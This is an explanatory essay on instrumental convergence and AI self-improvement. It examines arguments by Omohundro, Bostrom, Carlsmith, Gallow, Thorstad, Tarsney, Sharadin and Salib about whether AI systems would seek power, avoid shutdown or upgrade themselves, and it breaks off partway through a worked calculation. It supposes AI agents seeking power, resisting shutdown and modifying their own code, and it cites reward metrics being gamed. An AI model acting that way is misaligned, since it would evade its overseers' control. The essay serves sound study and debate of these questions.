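# Why AI systems that gain nothing from their own capability may still be pushed toward it

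## What does it mean for an AI system to be pushed toward capability it gains nothing from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating text, writing software or answering legal questions. Most leading systems are general-purpose, meaning that developers train one model on very large amounts of data and then use it for many different tasks. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

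Capability is how well and how widely a system can perform tasks, regardless of what it tends to do with that ability. It has risen fast. Leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched in 2022. Firms profit from this, and many users find it useful. It is far less clear whether the systems themselves are better off, and most people would say they are not.

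The claim that such systems will become more capable is easy to confuse with the claim that they will come to seek capability, or power, for themselves. Even overwhelming evidence for the first claim can leave the second unsettled.

### Two intuitions about wanting

A machine that wants nothing may seem to have no reason to become more capable. People study because they want a job or enjoy the subject, and it is hard to see why someone with no wants would bother. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a firm version of this view. He writes that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and that a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. He traces the difference between animals and AI systems to evolution, because an animal's genes gain or lose by what the animal does, while AI systems lack any such "locus of interest".

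The opposing intuition is that a system can become more capable without wanting to. Car engines, for example, have become far more efficient over a century although they have no desires. A reader who replied to Boudry's essay went further, claiming that an AI system needs no consciousness to evolve selfish strategies for replicating itself, because an environment that rewards open-ended optimisation is enough.

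These two replies support different conclusions. The engine example shows that a thing can improve without wanting to, because someone else improves it, and that is enough to support the claim that AI systems will become more capable. But the reader's comment is about what the systems themselves would do, and the engine example isn't evidence about that.

### Three senses of "gain"

People disagree partly because "gain" can mean at least three things when the one who gains may be a machine.

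In the everyday sense, a system gains when its welfare improves, meaning that something feels better for it or its existence goes better for it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define wellbeing as what is good for an entity in itself, not merely as a means to something else. This definition needs a restriction because, as they note, growing is in some sense good for a plant, but it does not follow that plants have wellbeing.

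A system gains in goal achievement when it hits its target more often, as a chess program does when it wins more games after an upgrade. A final goal is an outcome that a system appears, from its behaviour, to pursue for its own sake. Attributing such a goal to a program does not imply that the program enjoys reaching it.

Persistence means that the system, or copies of it, continue to exist because people or some other process keep it, copy it or give it more computers to run on. Biologists have long separated persistence from benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) uses the example of a herd of deer that becomes swifter over time because its swifter members escape predators more often and leave more offspring. Biologists can identify what selection acts on in such a case without claiming that it benefits. Who benefits is a separate question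 with more than one possible answer. For the biologist Richard Dawkins, the long-run beneficiaries are the surviving gene variants. They benefit only in a very weak sense, since hardly anyone supposes that life goes well or badly for a stretch of DNA.

Some theories of welfare reconnect the three senses. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a system with real desires is better off whenever it reaches its goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing systems may have such desires. Their main example is the language agent, a language model wrapped in software that stores observations, aims and plans as text and feeds them back to the model. One such agent, in a simulated town, aimed to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and worked their suggestions into the plan.

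Perfectionism is the theory that a good life consists in developing the capacities of one's own kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply it to Voyager, a Minecraft agent instructed to discover and accomplish as much as possible and become the best player in the world. Each time Voyager succeeds in making a new item, it adds the instructions for making it to a library of skills. On a perfectionist view, greater capability might be good for Voyager in itself, so the idea of capability it gains nothing from would be close to a contradiction.

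Some desire theorists, however, count only what genuinely attracts a subject, not mere dispositions to act. On their view, a system could reach its goals without being better off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have shown conclusively that AI systems have wellbeing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious. It takes no position on whether systems with wellbeing are already possible, and claims only that the technology exists to create some of their key properties. We can study why capability rises without settling whether AI systems have wellbeing, because in some cases nobody would explain the rise by the system's welfare.

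### A translation model and its replacement

Google's translation service is an example of an AI system pushed toward capability it gains nothing from. In 2016 it used phrase-based translation, a statistical method that translates a sentence a word or a few words at a time. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) presented a successor, a neural network that learns the whole mapping from input text to translated text. When people compared the two systems' translations of isolated simple sentences, the new one made about 60% fewer errors on average.

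In the version that Google sells to other businesses, the neural model became the default in April 2017, at the same price, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes*. The phrase-based model still handled requests that specified it and language pairs that the neural model did not support. On 2 August 2021 Google removed the phrase-based model and began sending those requests to the neural model too.

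The service became more capable, but the phrase-based model did not gain in any of the three senses. There is no sign that anything ever went well or badly for it. It had no goal that it could now reach more often, and it did not persist, since Google retired it.

The neural model is a slightly harder case, because Google did keep it, at least for some years. (Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that on 12 December 2025 Google announced another upgrade, this time with its Gemini models, and promised better handling of idioms and slang.) But the neural model cannot have become good at translation in order to be kept, because it did not exist before the engineers trained it.

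One might still say that the neural model had a goal, the score that its training raised, but a higher score did not necessarily mean better translations. Wu and colleagues tried refining their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to raise BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality. The BLEU scores rose, but human evaluators saw no corresponding improvement.

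The replacement as a whole did have beneficiaries, since users received better translations and Google had a better product to sell. A beneficiary is anyone who is better off because a system is more capable. That may be the developer, the user or the system itself, or there may be no beneficiary.

### How developers make and replace a model

A current general-purpose model goes through a longer process than Google's translator did, with several points at which some things are kept and others are discarded. The outline here follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

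Developers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, discard duplicates and try to filter out harmful material. They then pretrain a neural network, a large set of simple connected units in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The network works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, overwriting their previous values. After weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task.

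Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones. The rewards can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check on whether the answer is correct. Training strengthens the tendencies that led to reward and weakens those that led to penalty. Developers typically alternate between training and testing the model until the results meet their specification. If a version falls short, they train it further or abandon it.

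Before release, developers combine the model with other software. This may include filters, web access and "scaffolding", the code that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a plan. A system that takes actions in this way over many steps is an AI agent, whereas tool AI only gives answers for people to act on. After release, developers collect feedback and make updates, customers choose between competing products, and a newer model eventually replaces the old one.

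A model's abilities can also outlast the model. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student learns much of the teacher's skill.

What survives at these points changes from documents at the start to weights and tendencies, and finally to whole models and products. People compare whole models with each other mainly in evaluation, release and replacement. None of these steps requires the model to prefer any outcome.

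### Where the three pushes act

Three kinds of pressure can raise capability in systems that have no welfare at stake: the system's own reasoning, its developers' incentives, and selection.

A system's own reasoning can push it toward capability while it works on a task. Suppose a firm asks an agent to summarise ten thousand court records, and the agent can get through only a hundred an hour. A faster program for reading them would help, so the agent has an instrumental reason to write one, that is, a reason to do or acquire something because it helps reach some other goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have instrumental reasons for the same few things, including greater ability. In this example, the firm benefits from the faster program. The agent also gains in the sense that it achieves its goal, so "gains nothing" can only mean here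 that its welfare is not at stake. This push requires a goal and some grasp of what would serve it, and the phrase-based translator had neither.

Developer incentives act on the researchers, managers and investors who decide what to train and sell. Such an incentive exists whenever building or deploying a more capable system benefits those who do it, even if capability is only a by-product of what they want. Joseph Carlsmith gives an analogy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If people pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest way to make them, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. The developer and the user are usually the ones who benefit, and the incentive exists whether or not the system gains anything.

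Selection acts on a set of variants when some process keeps, copies or gives resources to some of them because of their traits. The variants might be settings of the weights, training runs, finished models or products. A variant's fitness is how much copying, continuation or resources it gets from the process. Fitter variants persist by definition, but neither the variant nor anyone else has to benefit from that.

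In today's industry people do most of the selecting, so developer incentives and selection often describe the same event. When Google removed its phrase-based model, it made a business decision and also eliminated a variant. The distinction is useful when selection favours something that no one chose. A test that looks only at results will pass any model that produces them, however it works internally, so developers may keep a trait they never noticed.

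### Capability, agency, power-seeking and selfishness

Arguments about AI often assume that a system has one of these properties and conclude that it has another. Carlsmith defines three of them separately. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

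A system can have one of these without the others. Carlsmith observes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, at least at the levels of performance he knew in 2021. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the board. A text model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily planning, since it may not be producing the text to advance any objective.

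Carlsmith expects a push toward agency, mainly because planning is useful for the work people want done, and partly because it might emerge in systems that developers train for something else. He is cautious about this, since his impression is that people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Agents have since become ordinary commercial products, which fits his point about usefulness but doesn't show that a system must be an agent to be highly capable.

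Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. He hypothesizes that suitably capable and strategic planners will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. He sets aside systems that value power for its own sake. His argument therefore requires a system that can plan and understands the world, but not one that cares about itself.

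Boudry holds that "goal" has two meanings. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across contexts and come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context and come with neither. He argues that people who fear AI domination confuse the second meaning with the first, and so expect AI systems to be selfish and hoard resources. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that AI systems will be selfish, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on that assumption. Boudry's claim that AI goals are narrow and short-lived does bear on Carlsmith's argument, because a system with a small task and little time has little use for power. That claim is empirical and may be true of only some systems.

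Researchers who assess the risk of losing control of AI make a similar distinction between capabilities, what a system can do, and propensities, what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensities in terms of how often and why systems use abilities that could undermine human control. The evidence on both is patchy. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), many evaluations report performance without connecting it to any risk of losing control, while other work offers high-level arguments and speculative scenarios with little systematic assessment of the abilities and tendencies they assume. A high score on a hacking test is evidence that a system can hack, but it is little evidence of whether the system would do so unasked. Control could also be lost for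 reasons other than a system's own tendencies. For example, the Singapore Consensus points out that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems.

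## Does an AI need to benefit from capability to have a reason to seek it?

The agent with ten thousand court records to summarise had a reason to write itself a faster reading program, and that reason did not depend on its own welfare. Stephen Omohundro (2008) generalised this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that AI systems which pursue goals will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it, rather than something like hunger or ambition. He was arguing against the assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless.

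In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro describes a chess program that people also want to use for checkers. If it can play only one game at a time, it needs a way to weigh chess against checkers. Economists represent such weights with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. These numbers describe the program's priorities and don't have to measure anything it enjoys.

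The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. Some things would help agents reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five such things: survival, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Cognitive enhancement, or becoming better at thinking, is the closest to capability. Bostrom was fairly careful about it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes a passage in which he writes of "special situations" where enhancement may enormously increase an agent's ability to achieve its final goals.

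Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system might want only to calculate the digits of pi. His argument, if sound, applies to that system too, although it would be odd to say that the system benefits from the digits.

### A scheduler that can upgrade itself

Suppose a firm uses an AI scheduler to plan one delivery round a day. Each plan succeeds with probability 0.6. The scheduler can spend one day rewriting its planning software. No round goes out that day, but each later plan succeeds with probability 0.9. Its goal is to have as many successful rounds as possible over T days.

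If the AI never upgrades, it can expect 0.6T successful rounds. If it upgrades on the first day, it can expect 0.9(T − 1), which is higher only when T is greater than 3.

| Days available | Expected successes without upgrade | Expected successes with upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 89.1 |

With ten days to go, a scheduler that maximizes expected successes will upgrade. The inequality has no term for the scheduler's pleasure, pride or survival. If we added one, for example by supposing that the scheduler enjoys planning well, it would upgrade a little sooner. But the expected successes, which benefit the firm and its customers, already give it sufficient reason to upgrade.

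The calculation depends on several premises, and the reason to upgrade disappears if we remove any one of them.

With a short horizon, the upgrade isn't worth the time it takes. A scheduler with two days left has no reason to start rewriting its software, however long it has already been running. Smaller improvements need longer horizons. If the upgrade raised the success rate only from 0.6 to 0.65, it would be worthwhile only on jobs longer than 13 days.

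The scheduler must also be able to choose the upgrade. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that any agent that is part of its environment, and can act on that environment in versatile ways, could in principle modify itself, for instance by changing its own source code. They add that more intelligent agents are more likely to learn that they can. But developers have a lot of control over whether an agent can do this in practice. If the scheduler can only output a list of routes, and nobody reads the list as a request for new software, it has no way to choose the upgrade.

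A ban on upgrading holds for every value of T if it is a rule that the scheduler never breaks, or if the scheduler lacks the permission needed to upgrade. If the ban is only a penalty, the gain from upgrading outweighs it on a long enough job, however large the finite penalty. With a penalty equal to losing three successful rounds, the scheduler obeys on jobs of up to 13 days and upgrades on longer ones. Raising the penalty to thirty rounds moves the threshold to 103 days.

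Finally, the system must choose actions by their outcomes. A program that always serves the oldest order first will keep doing so even if an upgrade would triple its success rate, because it never compares the outcomes with and without the upgrade. It is an open question whether advanced AI systems will make such comparisons. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that they maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. He calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the argument that any highly optimised agent must end up behaving this way. Like Carlsmith, though, he expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems because they are useful.

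### From "it would help" to "it will try"

In his definition, Bostrom claims that certain things would help many agents and infers that many agents will pursue them. Several philosophers reject this inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

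J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point about cost in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might well fail. Some people reply that these costs will be low for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the costs are low has already assumed something about what the system wants.

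Suppose, in the scheduler example, that the rewrite has a one-in-three chance of breaking the scheduler for good. If it attempts the upgrade, its expected successes are two thirds of 0.9(T − 1), or 0.6(T − 1), which is always less than the 0.6T it would expect without the attempt. The scheduler would be much better at its job with the upgrade, but it should never try to get it, however many days remain. So Goal Realization can be true while Goal Pursuit is false, even for an agent with only one goal and no scruples.

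The best reply to Thorstad and Gallow is that the gap is sometimes small. Many ways of becoming more capable take little effort, are reversible and don't harm anything else the system might value, so we can expect an agent to use them without assuming it is ruthless. An agent can write a short script, test it on a copy of the data and delete it if it fails. If a rewrite took the scheduler a tenth of a day instead of a whole day, and it could divide its work into tenths of a day too, the rewrite would save time on any job longer than about a third of a day.

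Thorstad mainly targets a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It says that a wide range of agents would pursue something like power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that people who fear a catastrophe need this claim. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks, and hardly any seek control over the whole world. A good argument that systems will write better software for themselves therefore falls far short of showing that they will take over.

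Defenders of the catastrophic claim often appeal to misalignment, meaning that a system has goals that are undesirable to humans. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, because developers reward the wrong thing and systems carry goals learned in training into situations where those goals no longer fit. He mentions an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to collect keys for their own sake. But he thinks such examples depend on very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

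This is decent evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do partway through a long task, when it has to notice by itself that a plan has become bad. Tests on language models that act as agents provide more direct evidence about that.

### What randomly chosen desires would favour

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. This is a fair test of Bostrom's thesis, since Bostrom claims that his list holds for a wide range of goals. Gallow represents Sia's desires as a function that gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies them. He then draws the numbers at random. Every world has the same expected number, numbers above the average are as likely as numbers equally far below it, and knowing one world's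 number doesn't help predict another's.

His first important result is that, in a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This holds even if one act is "upgrade" and the other is "don't", because a random desire is as likely to favour fewer successful deliveries as more of them, and as likely to favour a world in which Sia never touched its software as one in which it did. If we average over all possible desires, the advantage of the upgrade cancels out.

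With three or more options, the chances can differ. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia has a first bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that an act gives to each world. An act that is certain to produce one world scores 1, while an act that produces either of two worlds with equal probability scores about 0.71. The act with the certain result may be very good or very bad by Sia's desires, whereas an act that spreads its chances averages the good with the bad. Among several options, an act with a more extreme value is more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts that differ in this way have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

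This bias does not favor cognitive enhancement. Gallow thinks that, if anything, enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia cannot know in advance what it will choose once it is cleverer.

A second bias, which was on Bostrom's list, is toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose a. Changing them leads to one particular world, while keeping them lets Sia pick whichever of two worlds it likes better. If the values Sia assigns to these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the better of the two beats the single one with a chance of two in three. Gallow expects this mechanism to carry over to many decisions, though he does not claim that the result holds in every one.

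The third bias is toward acts that allow more choices later on. If a game offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one, Sia will very probably not take the first prize, since it is unlikely to prefer that prize to every later one. Gallow warns against reading this as a bias toward survival or power. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias favours roulette because it offers more possible choices.

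Survival, resources, technology and cognitive enhancement all fail Gallow's test. He concludes that the thesis has some truth but is mostly false, and that it gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

Whether an AI has a reason to seek capability depends a good deal on whether random desires are the right model. The delivery firm doesn't choose the scheduler's goal at random. It wants successful rounds, and if training works even moderately well, the scheduler will pursue something close to that. Gallow himself writes that a system trained for a particular task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the countless other desires, but he sets the point aside to examine Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

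Ordinary goals also have a structure that Gallow's random ones lack. If we know that a firm values ten successful rounds, we can be fairly sure that it values eleven a little more. In Gallow's model, we couldn't infer the second from the first. Greater ability is useful largely because outcomes come in degrees and an agent with a task usually wants more of the same thing. So his result is a strong objection to predicting self-improvement without knowing anything about a system's goals, but a weak one to a prediction that starts from a known task, as the scheduler calculation does.

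One may also object that Gallow never models an upgrade directly. His one-off decisions include no later choice in which a better mind would help. When he does consider later choices, he finds a bias toward having more of them, but whether an upgrade would give Sia more choices depends on the case.

If an upgrade might alter the system's goals, the second bias works against upgrading. The legal scholar Peter Salib has used this kind of concern to argue that AI systems may not want to improve themselves.

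### When more power is the better bet

Tarsney agrees with Gallow that earlier writers had not proved the general claim about power, but he thinks there is some truth in it. He treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent that can choose between a coin flip and a certain win therefore has more power than one that can only have the coin flip.

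He too uses random goals, but makes fewer assumptions than Gallow. He favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and assumes the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set, though it won't always, because its favourite lottery may be in both. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could do at least slightly better whatever it wanted, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set and would even take some risk to get it.

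Tarsney applies this to thinking ability by treating cognitive self-improvement as a way of getting more information out of the evidence one already has. Free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries, since the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. This is close to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1966, which says that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. So there is at least one form of cognitive enhancement that almost any such agent has some reason to accept and no reason to refuse.

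This seems to contradict Gallow, who finds no bias toward cognitive enhancement. Much of the difference comes from what each lets the agent care about. In Tarsney's model, the agent cares only about the final outcome, which it can reach by different routes. Gallow's agent, Sia, can also care about the route. It may prefer becoming cleverer and then counting the digits of pi to just counting them, or the reverse. Gallow defends this by arguing that real agents face real choices, and that we should not assume away the possibility that Sia would rather not interrupt its counting. That seems fair for an agent with unknown and possibly bizarre desires, but Tarsney's assumption looks closer to the truth for a system trained to produce results. However, training may also give such a system preferences about how it gets results.

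Tarsney's other condition is that getting the information requires no sacrifice, which is rarely true of real upgrades. The scheduler loses a day by upgrading, so although it can expect more successes over four days, it can no longer succeed on all four. If the firm needed four successes and anything less was worthless, the scheduler should not upgrade, because it has a 13% chance of a perfect run without the upgrade and none with it. Neither option offers everything the other does, so we have to know the goal to choose between them.

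He proves that this problem is general. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of one third each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others with one sixth each. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should take the first position, because it can then rule out the bad outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest should take the second, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third. No ranking of the two positions by power could predict both agents' choices.

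So power-seeking is the default only in some situations. Tarsney thinks the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning they could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would have reason to seek such power unless they already expected something very good without it, or seeking it had very large downsides. If AI agents instead share the world with many other agents, as in the present, and seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options, the argument may predict relatively little about their behaviour.

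He adds that an agent might be averse to seeking power, in which case it might not seek power however useful that would be. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

Thorstad focuses on that last point in his criticism of an earlier proof. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They showed that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Their model often represents shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

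Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there. Either we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour. He also doubts that swapped rewards describe agents that could easily have existed. A person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her has a swapped counterpart who prefers robbery, but it isn't luck that most people don't have that preference.

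This seems right, and it counts against any argument that treats training as a random draw. But there is still another reason to predict that systems will seek capability. If developers shape goals on purpose, they will mostly shape them toward finishing tasks, and greater ability is often useful to a system with such a goal.

### Do convergent reasons exist at all?

Sharadin denies that nearly all superintelligent agents would share dangerous reasons, such as a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. He does not deny that agents with different goals share some reasons, and he even accepts that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none at all.

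The words "rather than" are central to Sharadin's argument. On a natural view, an action promotes a goal if it makes reaching the goal more likely than it would be under some baseline. Philosophers have proposed several baselines, such as doing nothing, and Sharadin describes counterexamples to each. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing then promotes the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin prefers to compare actions with each other, so that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

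In Bostrom's argument, the claim that agents do better with extreme resources than with none is true but not frightening, because agents will seldom face only those two options. The claim that they do better with extreme resources than with moderate ones would be frightening, but it is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with the million.

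Some goals are open-ended. An agent that wants more digits of pi, for example, could presumably always use another computer. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from trying to get them. Trying to get extreme resources is usually harder than trying to get modest ones and may fail in worse ways, so even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better to aim lower.

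Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. A world in which someone has a million and one dollars doesn't match the goal of buying gum any better than a world in which they have a million, so the extra resources again don't promote the goal. This account doesn't explain well how preparation in general promotes a goal, since sharpening a saw doesn't by itself make the world more like one with a finished table. He notes that its supporters usually combine it with an account based on probability, and that brings back the need for comparisons.

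Sharadin's comparative method suits the scheduler well. Upgrading rather than carrying on as before promotes the goal when T is greater than 3, and upgrading rather than shutting down promotes it when T is greater than 1. The second comparison matters little, because the scheduler isn't limited to those two options. The best reply to Sharadin starts from the first, because the choice between improving a method and carrying on as before comes up in almost any long piece of work. His argument shows that we shouldn't infer a reason for limitless acquisition from that choice, but it doesn't rule out the modest reason to upgrade.

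His easy goals also weaken the modest reason, but don't always remove it. Suppose the scheduler needs only one successful round in ten days. Its chance of success is about 99.99% without the upgrade and roughly 0.01 percentage points higher with it. A system that cared only about that probability would still upgrade, but one that put even a small value on anything else, such as saving electricity or following its instructions closely, would not.

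### Narrow goals and long tasks

Boudry's view that goals set by a prompt or a program are narrow and depend on their context suggests an objection to the whole argument. Means-end reasoning covers only what a system takes into account. A chess program searches only through moves, so however good its search is, it will never include buying a faster processor or otherwise making itself better at chess.

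Narrow AI systems such as chess programs don't seek more capability, and most AI systems were narrow when Omohundro wrote. But "narrow" can describe either what a goal contains or what a system considers in pursuing it, and a system can be narrow in the first sense but not the second. Calculating digits of pi is a very narrow goal, yet an agent could pursue it with every computer it can reach. A chess program doesn't seek more computers because it chooses only among chess moves.

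Gallow gives a good example of a goal that keeps an agent from seeking self-improvement. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, it has no need to enhance its mind or develop new technology, and doing so would only delay the milk. The scheduler behaves the same way if it wants a single successful round as early as possible. It will wait about 1.7 days on average for a success if it works from the first day, and about 2.1 if it upgrades first. Sia's goal is narrow, but its urgency is the main reason Sia has no use for self-improvement. If Sia had to deliver milk to a whole city every morning for ten years, it would have good reason to think about better methods.

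Longer tasks also bring an agent's own abilities into its planning. A language agent works toward whatever objective its user states. If that takes minutes, the plan may never involve the agent's abilities, but over weeks the agent will repeatedly run into its own limits. It may lose track of earlier findings or read files too slowly, and these problems appear in its plan as causes of delay, alongside missing documents and unreliable websites. To deal with them, the agent only needs to recognize that the work is slow and that a better tool would speed it up, without thinking of itself as having hopes for the future.

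The objection still has some force, because a long task does not by itself give an agent ways to become more capable. Developers can keep an agent's tools fixed, deny it access to its own code, or end each session after a single document. In the last case, the agent never has more than one period ahead of it, so by the scheduler's arithmetic it should never stop to upgrade. But the firm still has all ten thousand records to process, so it has a long horizon and may decide to pay for the upgrade itself.

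## Would an AI choose to improve itself, and does its choice matter?

A system that pursues a goal has a reason to become more capable only if it expects to keep the goal afterwards. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this condition will often fail, so most AI systems that could improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. People worry that an AI system much more capable than its makers might pursue its own goals at their expense, and Salib points out that the same argument applies when the maker is itself an AI.

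His main example is a paper-clip-making system, AI1, that could build a more capable one, AI2. Suppose AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. If each system's score counts only the clips that system makes, AI1 has built a more capable competitor for the same steel.

AI1 could instead give both systems the same formula, so that a clip made by either counts for both. Salib thinks this could fail too, because a trained system may not care about the formula used to train it. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to value food and sex. In the same way, AI1 may have earned its rewards by bending metal into clips, and may now value the bending. AI2 may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then score better on the formula, but AI1 would see this as a disaster because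 AI2 doesn't value bending.

An AI would have to find its real values among its billions of weights to pass them on. Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to do this. He concluded that alignment, getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends, is about as hard for an AI as for people.

### The order in which abilities arrive

Salib argues that whether an AI system would refrain from self-improvement depends on three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its present goals. He considers every order in which these abilities could emerge.

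| Order of arrival | What the system does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

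Salib expects an AI system to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then learn to improve itself, and only then solve alignment, because easier problems usually get solved before harder ones. To recognize the risk, a system has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be very good at machine learning research. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Salib adds that most people can follow the case for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risks well but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research.

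He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He is less worried about the more dangerous orders than the table suggests. For example, if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI.

GPT-4's explanations, like GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours, are only weak evidence of what a model would notice by itself during a task. A system also probably doesn't need to know its own goals before it can do the research. If someone tells it which test score to raise, it needs to understand training methods but not its own values. Salib accepts that people might use systems like this to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. He doesn't count it as self-improvement, because the system isn't acting on its own goals.

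### How sure would the system have to be?

Salib's argument is qualitative, but we can put numbers on it using the delivery scheduler. Suppose the scheduler now achieves 0.6 of its goal, and a successor would achieve 0.9 if it shared the goal and 0 if it did not. We ignore the time the upgrade takes.

For the scheduler, a successor with the wrong goal is no better than a broken one. If the chance that the successor shares the scheduler's goal is p, improving is worth 0.9p and carrying on is worth 0.6, so improving is better only if p is greater than 2/3.

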